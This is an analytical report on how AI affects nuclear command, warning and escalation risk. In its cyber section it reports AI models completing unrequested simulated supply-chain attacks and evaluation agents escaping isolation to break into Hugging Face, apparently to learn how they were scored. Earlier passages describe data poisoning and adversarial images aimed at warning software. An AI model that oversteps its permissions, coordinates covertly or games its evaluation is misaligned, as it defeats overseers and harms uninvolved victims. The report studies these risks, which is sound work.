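Russia has already lost nuclear-capable weapons in a conventional war. It had about 67 nuclear-capable long-range bombers before 2025, and about 60 after Ukrainian drone attacks damaged several. Since 2020 Russian doctrine has listed attacks that undermine its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons among the possible grounds for nuclear use, but Russia did not respond that way. This supports Kroenig's view that states that lose nuclear forces have options besides nuclear use. It is a weak test of that view, though, because the losses left Russia's missiles and submarines intact, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with.

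### Do hypersonic missiles leave less time?

New hypersonic missiles differ from long-range ballistic warheads in their ability to manoeuvre at five times the speed of sound or more. Ballistic warheads already fly that fast as they re-enter the atmosphere. Some hypersonic missiles glide to the target after a rocket releases them, while others use an air-breathing engine.

An intercontinental glider therefore does not necessarily arrive sooner than an ordinary warhead. But it flies lower for much of the way, so ground radars detect it later. In Blair's timeline, radar confirms an attack between minutes 10 and 15. If that confirmation came at minute 20, the president would have to decide on satellite evidence alone or give up the chance to fire before impact. Because the glider can turn, warning staff would also find it harder to tell the president its target.

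Russia says it has equipped two missile regiments with a nuclear-armed glider, the Avangard. China has the largest arsenal of gliders, but most have only conventional roles. In 2021 China tested a glider on a system that can put a weapon into low orbit and bring it down from an unexpected direction. Long before that test, the United States had closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, leaving a gap in coverage that once seemed tolerable but now matters more.

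### Satellites that serve two kinds of war

American forces use the AEHF satellites mostly for conventional communications, though the same satellites would carry nuclear orders. GPS satellites, which guide conventional bombs and missiles, also carry most of the sensors that detect nuclear explosions. In a war over Taiwan, a Chinese commander might attack GPS to make American bombs less accurate. The attack would also remove some of the United States' ability to locate nuclear explosions, and American leaders might suspect that this was its purpose.

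Sharing of this kind began well before 2010. The larger change is in rivals' ability to attack the satellites. In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, called America's missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". Hays describes more frequent and sophisticated tests of Chinese and Russian anti-satellite weapons, as well as electronic and cyber attacks. He also mentions that Russia might put a nuclear weapon in low orbit.

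Threats to space systems and computer networks have grown since 2010, but they were not wholly new then. China had destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in 2007, and the Pentagon's 2010 nuclear review already discussed both threats.

Spreading the work among many small satellites makes each one less worth attacking. But if some of them also serve conventional forces, or belong to companies, an enemy has more reasons to attack the network during a conventional war. Separate satellites for nuclear use would avoid this problem, but would give an enemy an easily identifiable set of nuclear targets.

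### From 2010's optimism to six wars

President Obama's 2010 National Security Strategy said that "the specter of nuclear war has lifted" and that the major powers were at peace. But it also said that the risk of a nuclear attack had increased since the Cold War, referring mainly to the threat from terrorists and new nuclear states.

By March 2025 the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment was warning that the war in Ukraine could escalate unintentionally into a much larger war and might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Since the fighting of May 2025, the researchers Kristensen and Korda have considered sudden escalation between India and Pakistan a serious continuing concern. SIPRI warns that moving warheads from storage onto missiles and aircraft raises the risk of escalation, according to TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*.

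A change of tone in an official report may reflect the politics of the government publishing it as much as the danger it describes. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China said less about a looming challenge than recent editions had, and more about President Trump's efforts to stabilise relations. The report still described a growing Chinese arsenal.

SIPRI (2026) recorded six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three in 2024. Four of the six involved at least one nuclear-armed country. In total, they involved six of the world's nine nuclear-armed countries: Russia, the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Only the conflict between India and Pakistan had nuclear-armed countries on both sides.

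### Which risk, and since when?

The sceptical claim is mostly right about how an American president would receive a warning and order a launch, and probably right about Russia, though the evidence there is thinner. It is wrong about China, which is building a fast-launch system that it did not have in 2010. It is also wrong as a general claim about nuclear forces or political relations.

Unchanged procedures can also become more dangerous if states spend more time in crisis. In the simple model of mistaken launch used earlier, states spent 2 percent of the time in crisis and the yearly risk was about 0.01 percent. If they spent 10 percent of the time in crisis, with the same equipment, false-alarm rate and rules, the risk would be about 0.05 percent, nearly five times as high.

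The comparison also depends on its starting date. The years 2010 to 2013 were unusually calm between the major powers. New START had just come into force, and Russia had not yet seized Crimea. North Korea carried out a nuclear test in 2013, but almost any later year would look tense by comparison. Starting from 1983 instead would show a large fall in the number of warheads, and starting from October 2022 might suggest that the danger had eased.

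None of these comparisons isolates the effect of AI. China could have dug its silos and Russia could have built the Oreshnik without it.

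## What does AI do inside nuclear command systems, and with what direct effects?

Armed forces automated parts of nuclear command long before modern AI. The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Western writers often call the "dead hand". Soviet engineers designed it to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leaders who could order it. Former Soviet officers have described it as working roughly like this:

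1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it could, the decision stayed with the leadership.
4. If there had been explosions and contact was lost, the authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew fired command rockets, which flew over the country and radioed launch orders to the surviving missiles.

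These steps need only fixed rules. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official now at MIT, explains why the system appealed to the Soviet Union in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). A state that fears losing its leaders can let commanders fire on their own authority, or make clear who takes over. The Soviet Union had no clear line of succession, and its civilians and military did not trust each other, so it delegated the decision to a semi-automated system instead. Chris McGuire, the former official quoted earlier from ChinaTalk, thinks the United States does not need such a system because it can rely on its forces to carry out a valid order.

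Perimeter could have made a mistaken launch less likely. A Soviet leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a doubtful alarm was real, because retaliation no longer depended on his survival. But if the sensors had mistaken some other disaster for a nuclear attack while communications were down, the bunker crew would have been the last safeguard against a mistaken launch.

Long can imagine an insecure leader wanting an AI imitation of his own judgement to take over after his death. He puts this at the extreme end of the risks and doubts that anyone knows how faithful the imitation would be.

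### Is there already AI in nuclear command?

American missile warning already relies on rule-based programs, and people check the results. A Missile Defense Agency official said in Fox News' *Pentagon pursues AI for space war to stop anti-satellite weapons* (2019) that a formula gives a missile's speed, path and likely point of impact.

Programs of this kind are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. According to Mishra and Reiner, planners have preferred them for nuclear systems because people can check how they reach a result. Machine-learning software infers its own rules from examples, so it may behave in ways its designers did not foresee. Generative AI, which includes language models such as Claude, also produces new text or images.

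Some of the disagreement about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comes from different definitions of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once led the military AI programme Project Maven, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, reports that AI is already used in NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. The workshop counted rule-based programs as "classic AI", and Shanahan probably does not.

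In its 2025 statement to Congress, however, STRATCOM saw opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML stands for machine learning). This is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's claim, even if AI is defined narrowly.

The table separates what is documented from what people have claimed, proposed or guessed.

| State | Task | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Missile warning | Rule-based programs identify launches and calculate their paths | Documented |
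| United States | Combining sensor data | NORAD's Pathfinder software draws on more than 300 sensors | Documented |
| United States | Finding targets | Machine learning helps to sort the satellite images behind nuclear and other targeting | Documented |
| United States | Removing false missile tracks | A contractor was developing machine-learning software in 2024 | In development |
| United States | Alerts with confidence scores | The Pentagon invited bids in September 2026 | Sought |
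| United States | Network defence and maintenance | Specialists report work but give few details | Claimed |
| United States | Advice to the president | Analysts have suggested several forms | Proposed |
| Russia | Retaliation if leaders are dead | Perimeter, in outline; whether it now contains modern AI is unclear | Documented / guessed |
| China | Command in general | Outside experts expect more use of AI and more central control | Guessed |
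| Other nuclear states | Supporting tasks | Analysts assume that many use AI for these | Guessed |

Most of the documented entries are American because the United States publishes far more than its rivals. The experts on China at the 2025 workshop acknowledged that they had little public information. They were also unsure whether Xi Jinping, who has concentrated power in his own hands, would trust a machine's judgement.

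In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses of AI were a low priority even at the Pentagon, though they said work continued on using it to defend NC3 networks against hackers. A low-priority project can still have a large effect if it changes what the president hears. Planning and intelligence, which the Pentagon is prioritising, also supply information that leaders would use in a nuclear crisis.

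### From combining data to planning strikes

Before Pathfinder, the data NORAD received from military, civilian government and commercial sensors stayed in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner report that combining the data has let operators assess threats faster.

Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a Pentagon request for software that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence into alerts with confidence scores. The Pentagon wants the alerts within five seconds, and preferably two. They could go to analysts or directly into automated command systems. The request covers space and missile threats in general and does not show that the software would feed nuclear launch decisions, but the same missile tracks could matter to both missile defence and nuclear warning. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment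 for the US Space Force, says that missile tracking and interceptors must be integrated with AI.

Other software might predict a launch before it happens, which the military calls "left of launch". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) argues from contracts and commanders' statements that AI is entering American systems for this purpose. This is the magazine's interpretation, and contracts do not show how well such a system works or whether a nuclear commander relies on it.

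The first use of AI in planning is sorting images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses American satellite imagery, has more pictures than its staff could examine, so machine learning does part of the initial processing. Long thinks this may prevent errors like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. AI could also generate strike options outside existing war plans. Pranay Vaddi, the other former official in the ChinaTalk conversation, suggests that it could track which targets had already been destroyed, so that a president would not order further attacks on them.

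Using AI for maintenance and communications is less controversial. Software can look for patterns in equipment data that come before a failure, and it could reroute a launch order if an attack had cut the usual links. Long also thinks AI could prevent mistakes in handling weapons. In 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear missiles across the country without its crew knowing the warheads were real. A tracking system that detected the missing warheads would have made nuclear forces safer without being involved in the launch decision.

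### Would AI have caught the old false alarms?

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could reduce false alarms. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of real launches, or look for odd sensor readings that suggest a fault.

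The four false alarms described earlier give a rough idea of how much this might help. A program that looked for odd readings might have caught the faulty chip of June 1980, because the numbers it produced kept changing and differed between command posts. Comparing heat signatures might have exposed the Soviet false alarm of 1983, because sunlight reflected from clouds does not necessarily behave like a rocket's exhaust.

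The other two alarms would have been harder for AI. The exercise data of November 1979 imitated a full Soviet attack, so software trained to recognise attacks might have classified it as one. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 was real. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the Russian radar crews. Software that recognised rockets better would have confirmed the launch, but the crews needed to know the reason for it. Agahi also distinguishes between detecting a launch and understanding its political and military context.

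Long suggests giving the software some of that context, such as intelligence on an opponent's nuclear readiness and submarine patrols. This could show that an alarm is implausible in calm times, but in a crisis it could lead people to count the same evidence twice. For example, the software might raise its score because an opponent's submarines had left port. If the president then gave the score extra weight because of those same submarines, he would be more confident than the evidence justified.

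Long judges that the risk of a false alarm from AI is "likely modest" compared with the risk in today's semi-automated system. That is plausible for well-tested software that does a narrow job, but he gives no figures.

### Why a rarer false alarm is more believable

Fewer false alarms are plainly good, but they also change how people should treat the next alarm. Bayes's theorem shows how. The chance that an alarm is right depends on the daily chance of attack (*p*), the share of attacks that the system detects (*d*), and the daily chance of a false alarm when there is no attack (*f*):

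chance that an alarm is right = d × p / [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

Suppose, using invented figures, that the daily chance of attack is 1 in 10 million in calm and 1 in 10,000 in a crisis. The system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a million. An alarm is then right about 9 percent of the time in calm (0.000000099 divided by 0.000001099) and 99 percent of the time in a crisis.

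| False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right in calm | Chance that an alarm is right in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One day in a million | 9% | 99% |
| One day in 10 million | 50% | 99.9% |

If AI cut false alarms tenfold, the chance that an alarm in a calm period was real would rise from 9 percent to about 50 percent. Improving detection from 99 to 99.9 percent would have much less effect, raising the 9 percent by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

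The effect of fewer false alarms on mistaken launches depends on how leaders respond to alarms. If they were willing to fire in proportion to the chance that an alarm was right, a tenfold cut in false alarms would reduce mistaken launches by about 90 percent in a crisis but only 45 percent in calm. If a leader instead fired whenever that chance exceeded 40 percent, then in calm he would never fire with the old system but would fire on every alarm with the new one, including the false ones. His risk of a mistaken launch in calm would rise from zero to one in 10 million a day, although the crisis risk would still fall tenfold.

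This is no reason to keep bad sensors. It is a reason for governments not to make launching easier as their warning improves.

Staff also need to know the false-alarm rate, but they cannot measure one this low. A false alarm on one day in 10 million is about one every 27,000 years, so they would have to rely on simulations and the developer's estimates. If they believed that AI had cut false alarms tenfold when it had not cut them at all, they would give an alarm in a calm period a 50 percent chance of being right when the true chance was 9 percent. Shanahan calls this kind of problem "false confidence".

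### More time, or less?

Supporters also hope that AI will give leaders longer to think. In Blair's timeline, the warning teams make their first assessment three minutes after the first satellite detection, so even instant analysis would save at most three minutes at this stage. That is a lot when the president has about seven, and Vaddi thinks even a few minutes matter.

But AI cannot make the missiles visible to ground radar any earlier. The president would get his extra minutes before radar had confirmed the attack, when the evidence was weakest. The extra minutes would help him only if he used them to ask questions or wait.

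The 2025 workshop discussed the opposite danger, that rapid analysis would push leaders to decide sooner. An official who receives a confident assessment and a list of options at minute 5 may see no reason to wait. According to the workshop's summary, governments can also give leaders more time without AI. For example, a president prepared to absorb a first strike could have hours to decide.

### How errors could reach a president

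Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to question it. For example, a warning officer might see a 96 percent chance of attack on her screen. She could accept the figure without doing anything more, but to reject it she would have to explain within a minute or two why she knows better than a system that has been right for years, and she would take the blame if she were wrong. Over time, officers who rarely overrule the software may lose the skill to do so.

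If the warning satellites Stanislav Petrov monitored in 1983 had a better record, they would have deserved more trust, so a rare mistake would have been harder to catch. A human check is therefore less useful than it appears if the checker relies on the same software.

Automation bias can also be overstated. In a paper for the 2025 workshop, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute notes that some people distrust machines and ignore good analysis. The institute campaigns on AI risks and funded both of the federation's reports. Shanahan expects crisis pressure to make people trust machines too much, but offers no measurements to support this. Experiments on trust in machines, discussed later in this report, are better evidence.

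Fabricated information is mainly a problem with generative AI. A program that sorts radar tracks can misclassify an object, but a language model can write that a submarine has left port when no source reported it. In Foreign Affairs, Erin Dumbacher cites this flaw as a reason to keep people in control of early warning, according to *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, Dnes.bg's Bulgarian summary of her article.

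It is unclear whether any state uses generative AI inside NC3. Shanahan worries more about its use outside NC3. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on Russian troops, and a colleague might then use that summary in a briefing for the president. Nobody in the room would know that a model had written part of the briefing. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which seems an easy precaution.

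A shortage of data limits other kinds of AI. Software can learn from many test launches what a missile looks like, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so it has no real examples of one or of how a rival behaves just before ordering one. Exercises and simulations can only provide examples based on their designers' guesses. Software may also perform worse when conditions differ from its training data, as they would if an opponent used a new kind of missile or attacked the sensors first.

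Hidden faults matter most when several systems share the same software. Checking satellites against radar works only if the two rarely fail together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each wrongly indicates an attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. Now suppose that one AI program processes data from both, and that a fault in it makes both wrongly indicate an attack on one day in 100,000. False alarms confirmed by both would become 11 times as common. With the earlier figures for attack and detection, an alarm confirmed by both in a calm period would be right about 0.9 percent of the time, but staff who did not know about the fault would still put the chance at 9 percent.

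Ordinary software can cause the same problem, as it did in 1979 when the exercise data reached several command posts at once. Machine learning makes the problem worse because even experts often cannot explain why a system gave a particular answer. Shanahan warns that small errors could also spread from one AI system to the next until they distorted the whole picture.

An opponent could cause errors deliberately. It might alter the examples a system learns from, known as data poisoning, so that the software later ignored one type of missile. It might also alter an image in ways that no person would notice but that would make the software misread it. Either method could hide a real attack or produce a false warning of one. Vaddi regards such tampering as a new version of an old cyber problem and suspects scholars overemphasize it, given how little AI is used in nuclear decision support. McGuire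 adds that AI can help detect fakes. Both points are reasonable, but an attacker has to succeed only once, and the victim might not find out until a crisis.

### Should AI advise on nuclear decisions?

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that a person should decide on the first use of nuclear weapons, and several governments have pledged this. The disagreement is about the steps before that decision.

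McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He expects AI to bring large benefits in detection and early warning, but he would not let it order the use of nuclear weapons. He thinks removing the president from that decision would add a great deal of risk for little gain, because the United States has already planned for the loss of its leaders. He expects that once nuclear war had begun, AI would make many decisions, perhaps including some about further nuclear use.

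Advice can settle a decision before a leader formally makes it, which is the difficulty with McGuire's line. Long describes how this could happen gradually. American presidents already have the "Black Book", a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add three-dimensional displays and links to databases. Later the software might offer information that the president seemed to want but had not requested, and finally recommend a course of action. Each step looks reasonable, but Long thinks each probably adds risk. Participants at the federation's 2026 meeting thought that AI in decision support could present extreme risks.

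In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues for going well up this ladder. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants American planners to have AI models of Chinese leaders. In his invented example, a planner asks what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack on the base in Guam, and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this answer as one input among several. Peters argues that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

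That condition is very hard to establish. China has never used nuclear weapons in response to an attack, so nobody can check whether events that a model rates at 10 percent happen a tenth of the time. In the Carnegie workshops, experts' estimates for a single crisis with China differed by twenty orders of magnitude. A model built on such judgements could combine them into a single number that hides the disagreement, and a commander under pressure might treat that number as reliable.

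Peters could fairly reply that planners already guess how China would react, often without writing down their reasons. To use a model, they would at least have to state their assumptions, and it might suggest a response they had overlooked. This is a good argument for using one in peacetime, when staff have months to change the assumptions and see how much the answer changes. The argument is much weaker ten minutes into an attack, when a president would see the 68 percent and have no time to ask where it came from.

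## How could AI change nuclear risk beyond its direct effects?

AI could put a government in more danger even if the government kept it out of all its nuclear command posts. A rival might use AI to look for the government's submarines, to win a conventional war before its leaders can react, or to break into its networks. Someone might release a fake video during a crisis. The government might also decide that it is losing a race for AI and has to act while it still can.

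The evidence for these five indirect effects is uneven. In the verdicts below, "observed" means something has happened publicly. "Plausible" means each step has some support, but nobody has documented the whole chain. "Speculative" means at least one essential step has no evidence yet.

### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

Mutual assured destruction, in which each of two rivals can devastate the other even after being struck first, depends on weapons that an attacker cannot find. In a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani asked whether AI would change that. They think deterrence will probably survive, but that states may do dangerous things to preserve it, and they explained their reasoning in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

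To find a submarine, software would have to combine several weak signals, such as sound from underwater microphones, the small disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and faint surface wakes that satellite radar might detect. Underwater drones could carry more sensors, and intercepted messages could narrow the search. Machine learning suits this work because it can pick out patterns too faint for a person to notice.

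Submarines are hard to find underwater. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, underwater drones have limited endurance, and a drone that finds a submarine has to report it without revealing itself.

China is nonetheless developing a "Transparent Ocean" programme. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes its five layers: seabed sensors joined by cable, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software to combine the data. Parts of it are still at the research and prototype stage. Horowitz thinks the difficulty of communicating underwater makes a transparent ocean unlikely, but he expects a growing threat to the US Navy in narrower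 areas such as the Taiwan Strait. This is less of a threat to nuclear deterrence, because the submarines that would fight around Taiwan are mainly attack submarines, while American missile submarines can stay far away in the open ocean.

Experts disagree about how far AI will expose submarines. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, thinks AI is making the ocean transparent, and Asia Times reports that he expects this could happen by the mid-2030s. Asia Times also cites Chinese articles claiming that an AI system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reply that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors and probably a great deal of data on the target vessels. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues,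 was more pessimistic about submarines' chances of staying hidden, and according to its subtitle the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable".

The evidence that missile submarines will stay hard to find looks stronger. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that the only real improvement came from applying AI to passive sonar, which listens for submarines without sending out sound. He calls this improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because navies can use the same sensors to protect their own submarines. According to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), ocean warming is also helping submarines hide by shortening the range of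 acoustic detection in most of the areas the paper covers.

Missiles on trucks are easier to find. Satellites can see them and armies parade them, so a rival has plenty of pictures for training an algorithm. But a launcher's location soon goes out of date. If the launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area is four times as large, although roads and terrain limit where a truck can go. The owner can also hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or, in a war, attack the satellites.

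An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy nearly all of the other country's launchers. The table assumes that this country has 100 launchers and that the attacker's chance of destroying each one does not depend on whether the others are destroyed.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
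| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

In a real attack, failures would cluster, because one wrong assumption about decoys could leave dozens of launchers intact. The attacker also could not test the whole system beforehand.

Winter-Levy says most academics think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack, because even 10 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. But American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, AI matters well before it can find every launcher. Missile defences would matter more too, since a system that could not stop a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a first strike. However, AI does not remove the problem that decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors.

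At 90 percent, the attack would almost certainly fail to disarm the country, but the country would still have reason to fear losing about 90 launchers. It also cannot tell how good the attacker is. A network of seabed sensors is hard to hide, but a rival could improve its image-analysis software without anyone noticing.

Frightened states may then take risky precautions. Winter-Levy's examples include giving lower-ranking officers authority to fire, driving launchers faster, which causes more accidents, and sending fewer messages to launcher crews. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), written for a Texas National Security Review roundtable, Horowitz adds that the states most likely to take risks with AI in their own nuclear systems are those with little confidence in their second strike. He names North Korea and possibly Pakistan. Fear of a rival's AI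 could therefore lead a state to use AI dangerously in its own NC3.

An AI-enabled strike that disarms a major nuclear power is speculative, but states could plausibly take dangerous precautions against one. The fear of such a strike exists, since Horowitz reports that the Chinese navy's internal documents describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to American surveillance. There is no public evidence, though, that AI in particular has made any state change its nuclear posture.

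### War that moves too fast for leaders

Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act before an opponent can respond. A nuclear-armed state that expects to fight an opponent with this advantage may fear losing its capital or its commanders before anyone can make a considered decision. It could prepare by adopting launch on warning, or by letting commanders fire without new orders. Those rules would probably stay in force between crises. In the simple model of mistaken launch, they would therefore raise the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch in calm periods as well as in crises.

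Speed also makes it harder to stop a war. If a government needs six hours to agree on a ceasefire offer and the enemy attacks every twelve hours, the offer can arrive before the next attack. If the enemy attacks every two hours, about three more attacks will come first, and each may change what the government is willing to offer. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that shorter decision times could undermine hotlines in this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry about swarms of autonomous drones that do great damage without crossing an obvious nuclear red line.

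The American campaign against Iran is the best evidence that AI has sped up targeting, though Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons with AI targeting could hit nuclear-related sites, and says India launched "such an attack" on Pakistan in 2025. But public accounts of the strike, which hit an airbase, do not show that AI chose the target or that India was aiming at Pakistan's nuclear planners.

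Horowitz gives a good reason for doubt in his roundtable article. Nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, and a quick defeat does not necessarily remove their ability to retaliate, since a missile submarine at sea can still fire after the army has lost. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation. This objection is weaker where nuclear and conventional command systems are entangled, because a fast conventional attack could then damage both.

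In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the same roundtable, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) point out that drones, cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles have not so far led to nuclear escalation in Ukraine. But that war has lasted more than four years, so it is a poor test of what happens when a nuclear power faces defeat within days.

AI has made targeting faster. This could plausibly change nuclear posture, but no state has publicly given AI as its reason for adopting launch on warning or for letting commanders fire on their own authority.

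### False video and audio

Fake content could mislead a leader directly, or anger the public so much that the leader finds it hard to back down. Neither requires advanced technology. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter to a made-up news story in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, writing that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the exchange went no further.

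AI makes it easy to add a familiar face and voice to a story like that. Fabricated videos of both governments circulated in May 2025, although no known decision depended on them. The forger could also be a third party that wants two nuclear powers to fight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) includes third parties among those who could use advanced AI for deception.

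The main objection is that leaders do not have to rely on video clips. They have intelligence agencies, satellites and telephones, and launch orders go through coded channels. Leaders should also trust recordings less once they know how easy fakes are to make.

The effect of that distrust can be large. In an example with invented numbers, a recording appears in which an enemy general orders a nuclear attack. Before hearing it, a leader puts the chance that the order exists at 1 percent. In a world with few fakes, such a recording might surface half the time when there is a real order and 1 percent of the time when there is none. By Bayes's theorem, the leader should now put the chance at about 34 percent. If fakes become easy to make and such a recording surfaces 25 percent of the time when there is no order, the chance falls to about 2 percent. A leader who has not adjusted to this change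 would still put it at 34 percent, which is far too high.

Being well informed therefore makes a leader harder to fool, but also harder to reassure. Suppose a president truthfully explains on video that a missile launch was an accident. The explanation helps only if the other side believes it. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, its main problem was that it stayed silent for two days. In a crisis full of fakes, even a prompt explanation might do less good unless it came through a channel that both sides trusted.

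Public anger is harder to deal with, because a government may know that a video of a massacre is fake and still face crowds demanding revenge. Fakes have been observed in crises, and it is plausible that they affect nuclear risk through public pressure. It is speculative that a fake alone would lead a government to use nuclear weapons.

### Break-ins and mistaken blame

AI could help an intruder find and exploit software flaws in a warning or command network. The intruder might block orders or insert false data. Even an intruder who only wanted to spy could cause alarm if the victim noticed, because the access that lets a state read messages may also let it block them. The victim might conclude that a first strike was about to begin, and might also blame the wrong country.

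AI's cyber skill has grown quickly in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in its safety framework. The UK AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. Such attacks tamper with software that victims install themselves, so they might affect networks with no direct internet connection.

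AI agents have also entered real systems without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Rendall and colleagues cite this incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward.

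None of this evidence concerns nuclear systems. A company that serves the public over the internet is a much easier target than a military network, and a simulation may leave out the most important defences.

Winter-Levy gives further reasons to doubt that such an attack would work. Nuclear command networks are probably among a state's best-protected networks, with several channels that use different software and frequencies. An intruder would need to stay inside for a long time, risking discovery. It could not safely test its malware on the real network, so it would have to build a copy from incomplete knowledge. Even cutting a country's command links might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to be opened if the government has been destroyed.

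Those are strong reasons to doubt that a state could disarm a rival by hacking, but they are much less reassuring about mistaken blame, because an intrusion can cause alarm even if it achieves nothing. The Hugging Face attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If something similar had hit a Pakistani military network on the second day of the four-day conflict in May 2025, Pakistan would have had good reason to suspect India, and the true explanation might have come too late to affect its response.

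Growing cyber skill in AI and unauthorised intrusions by AI agents have been observed. An intrusion into a nuclear-related network could plausibly start or worsen a crisis. Using AI to disable a major power's entire nuclear command system is speculative.

### A race that tempts a rival to strike

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Some people think the first country to build either could dominate the rest. If a rival government believes this, it may prefer to attack now rather than be dominated later.

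A very cold calculation shows what this temptation depends on. Ignoring every other cost, an attack looks worthwhile only if

s × q × L > r × N

Here *q* is the chance that the rival will achieve dominance if it is not attacked, *L* is the harm this dominance would do, and *s* is the chance that an attack would prevent it. On the other side, *r* is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war and *N* is the harm of that war.

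If a leader thinks a rival's dominance would be half as bad as nuclear war and has a 20 percent chance of happening, and that an attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping it, the attack makes sense only if the chance of it causing nuclear war is below 5 percent. Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would probably be riskier than that. But if the leader thinks dominance is 80 percent likely and as bad as nuclear war, the limit rises to 40 percent. Claims that the winner will rule the world are therefore dangerous even if they are false. Covert sabotage is tempting even to much less fearful leaders, because it seems less likely to start a war.

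*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that great powers keep the peace by threatening to disable a rival's AI project if the rival tries to gain dominance. The threat would discourage each of them from trying. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* says the great powers would have to calibrate this strategy carefully.

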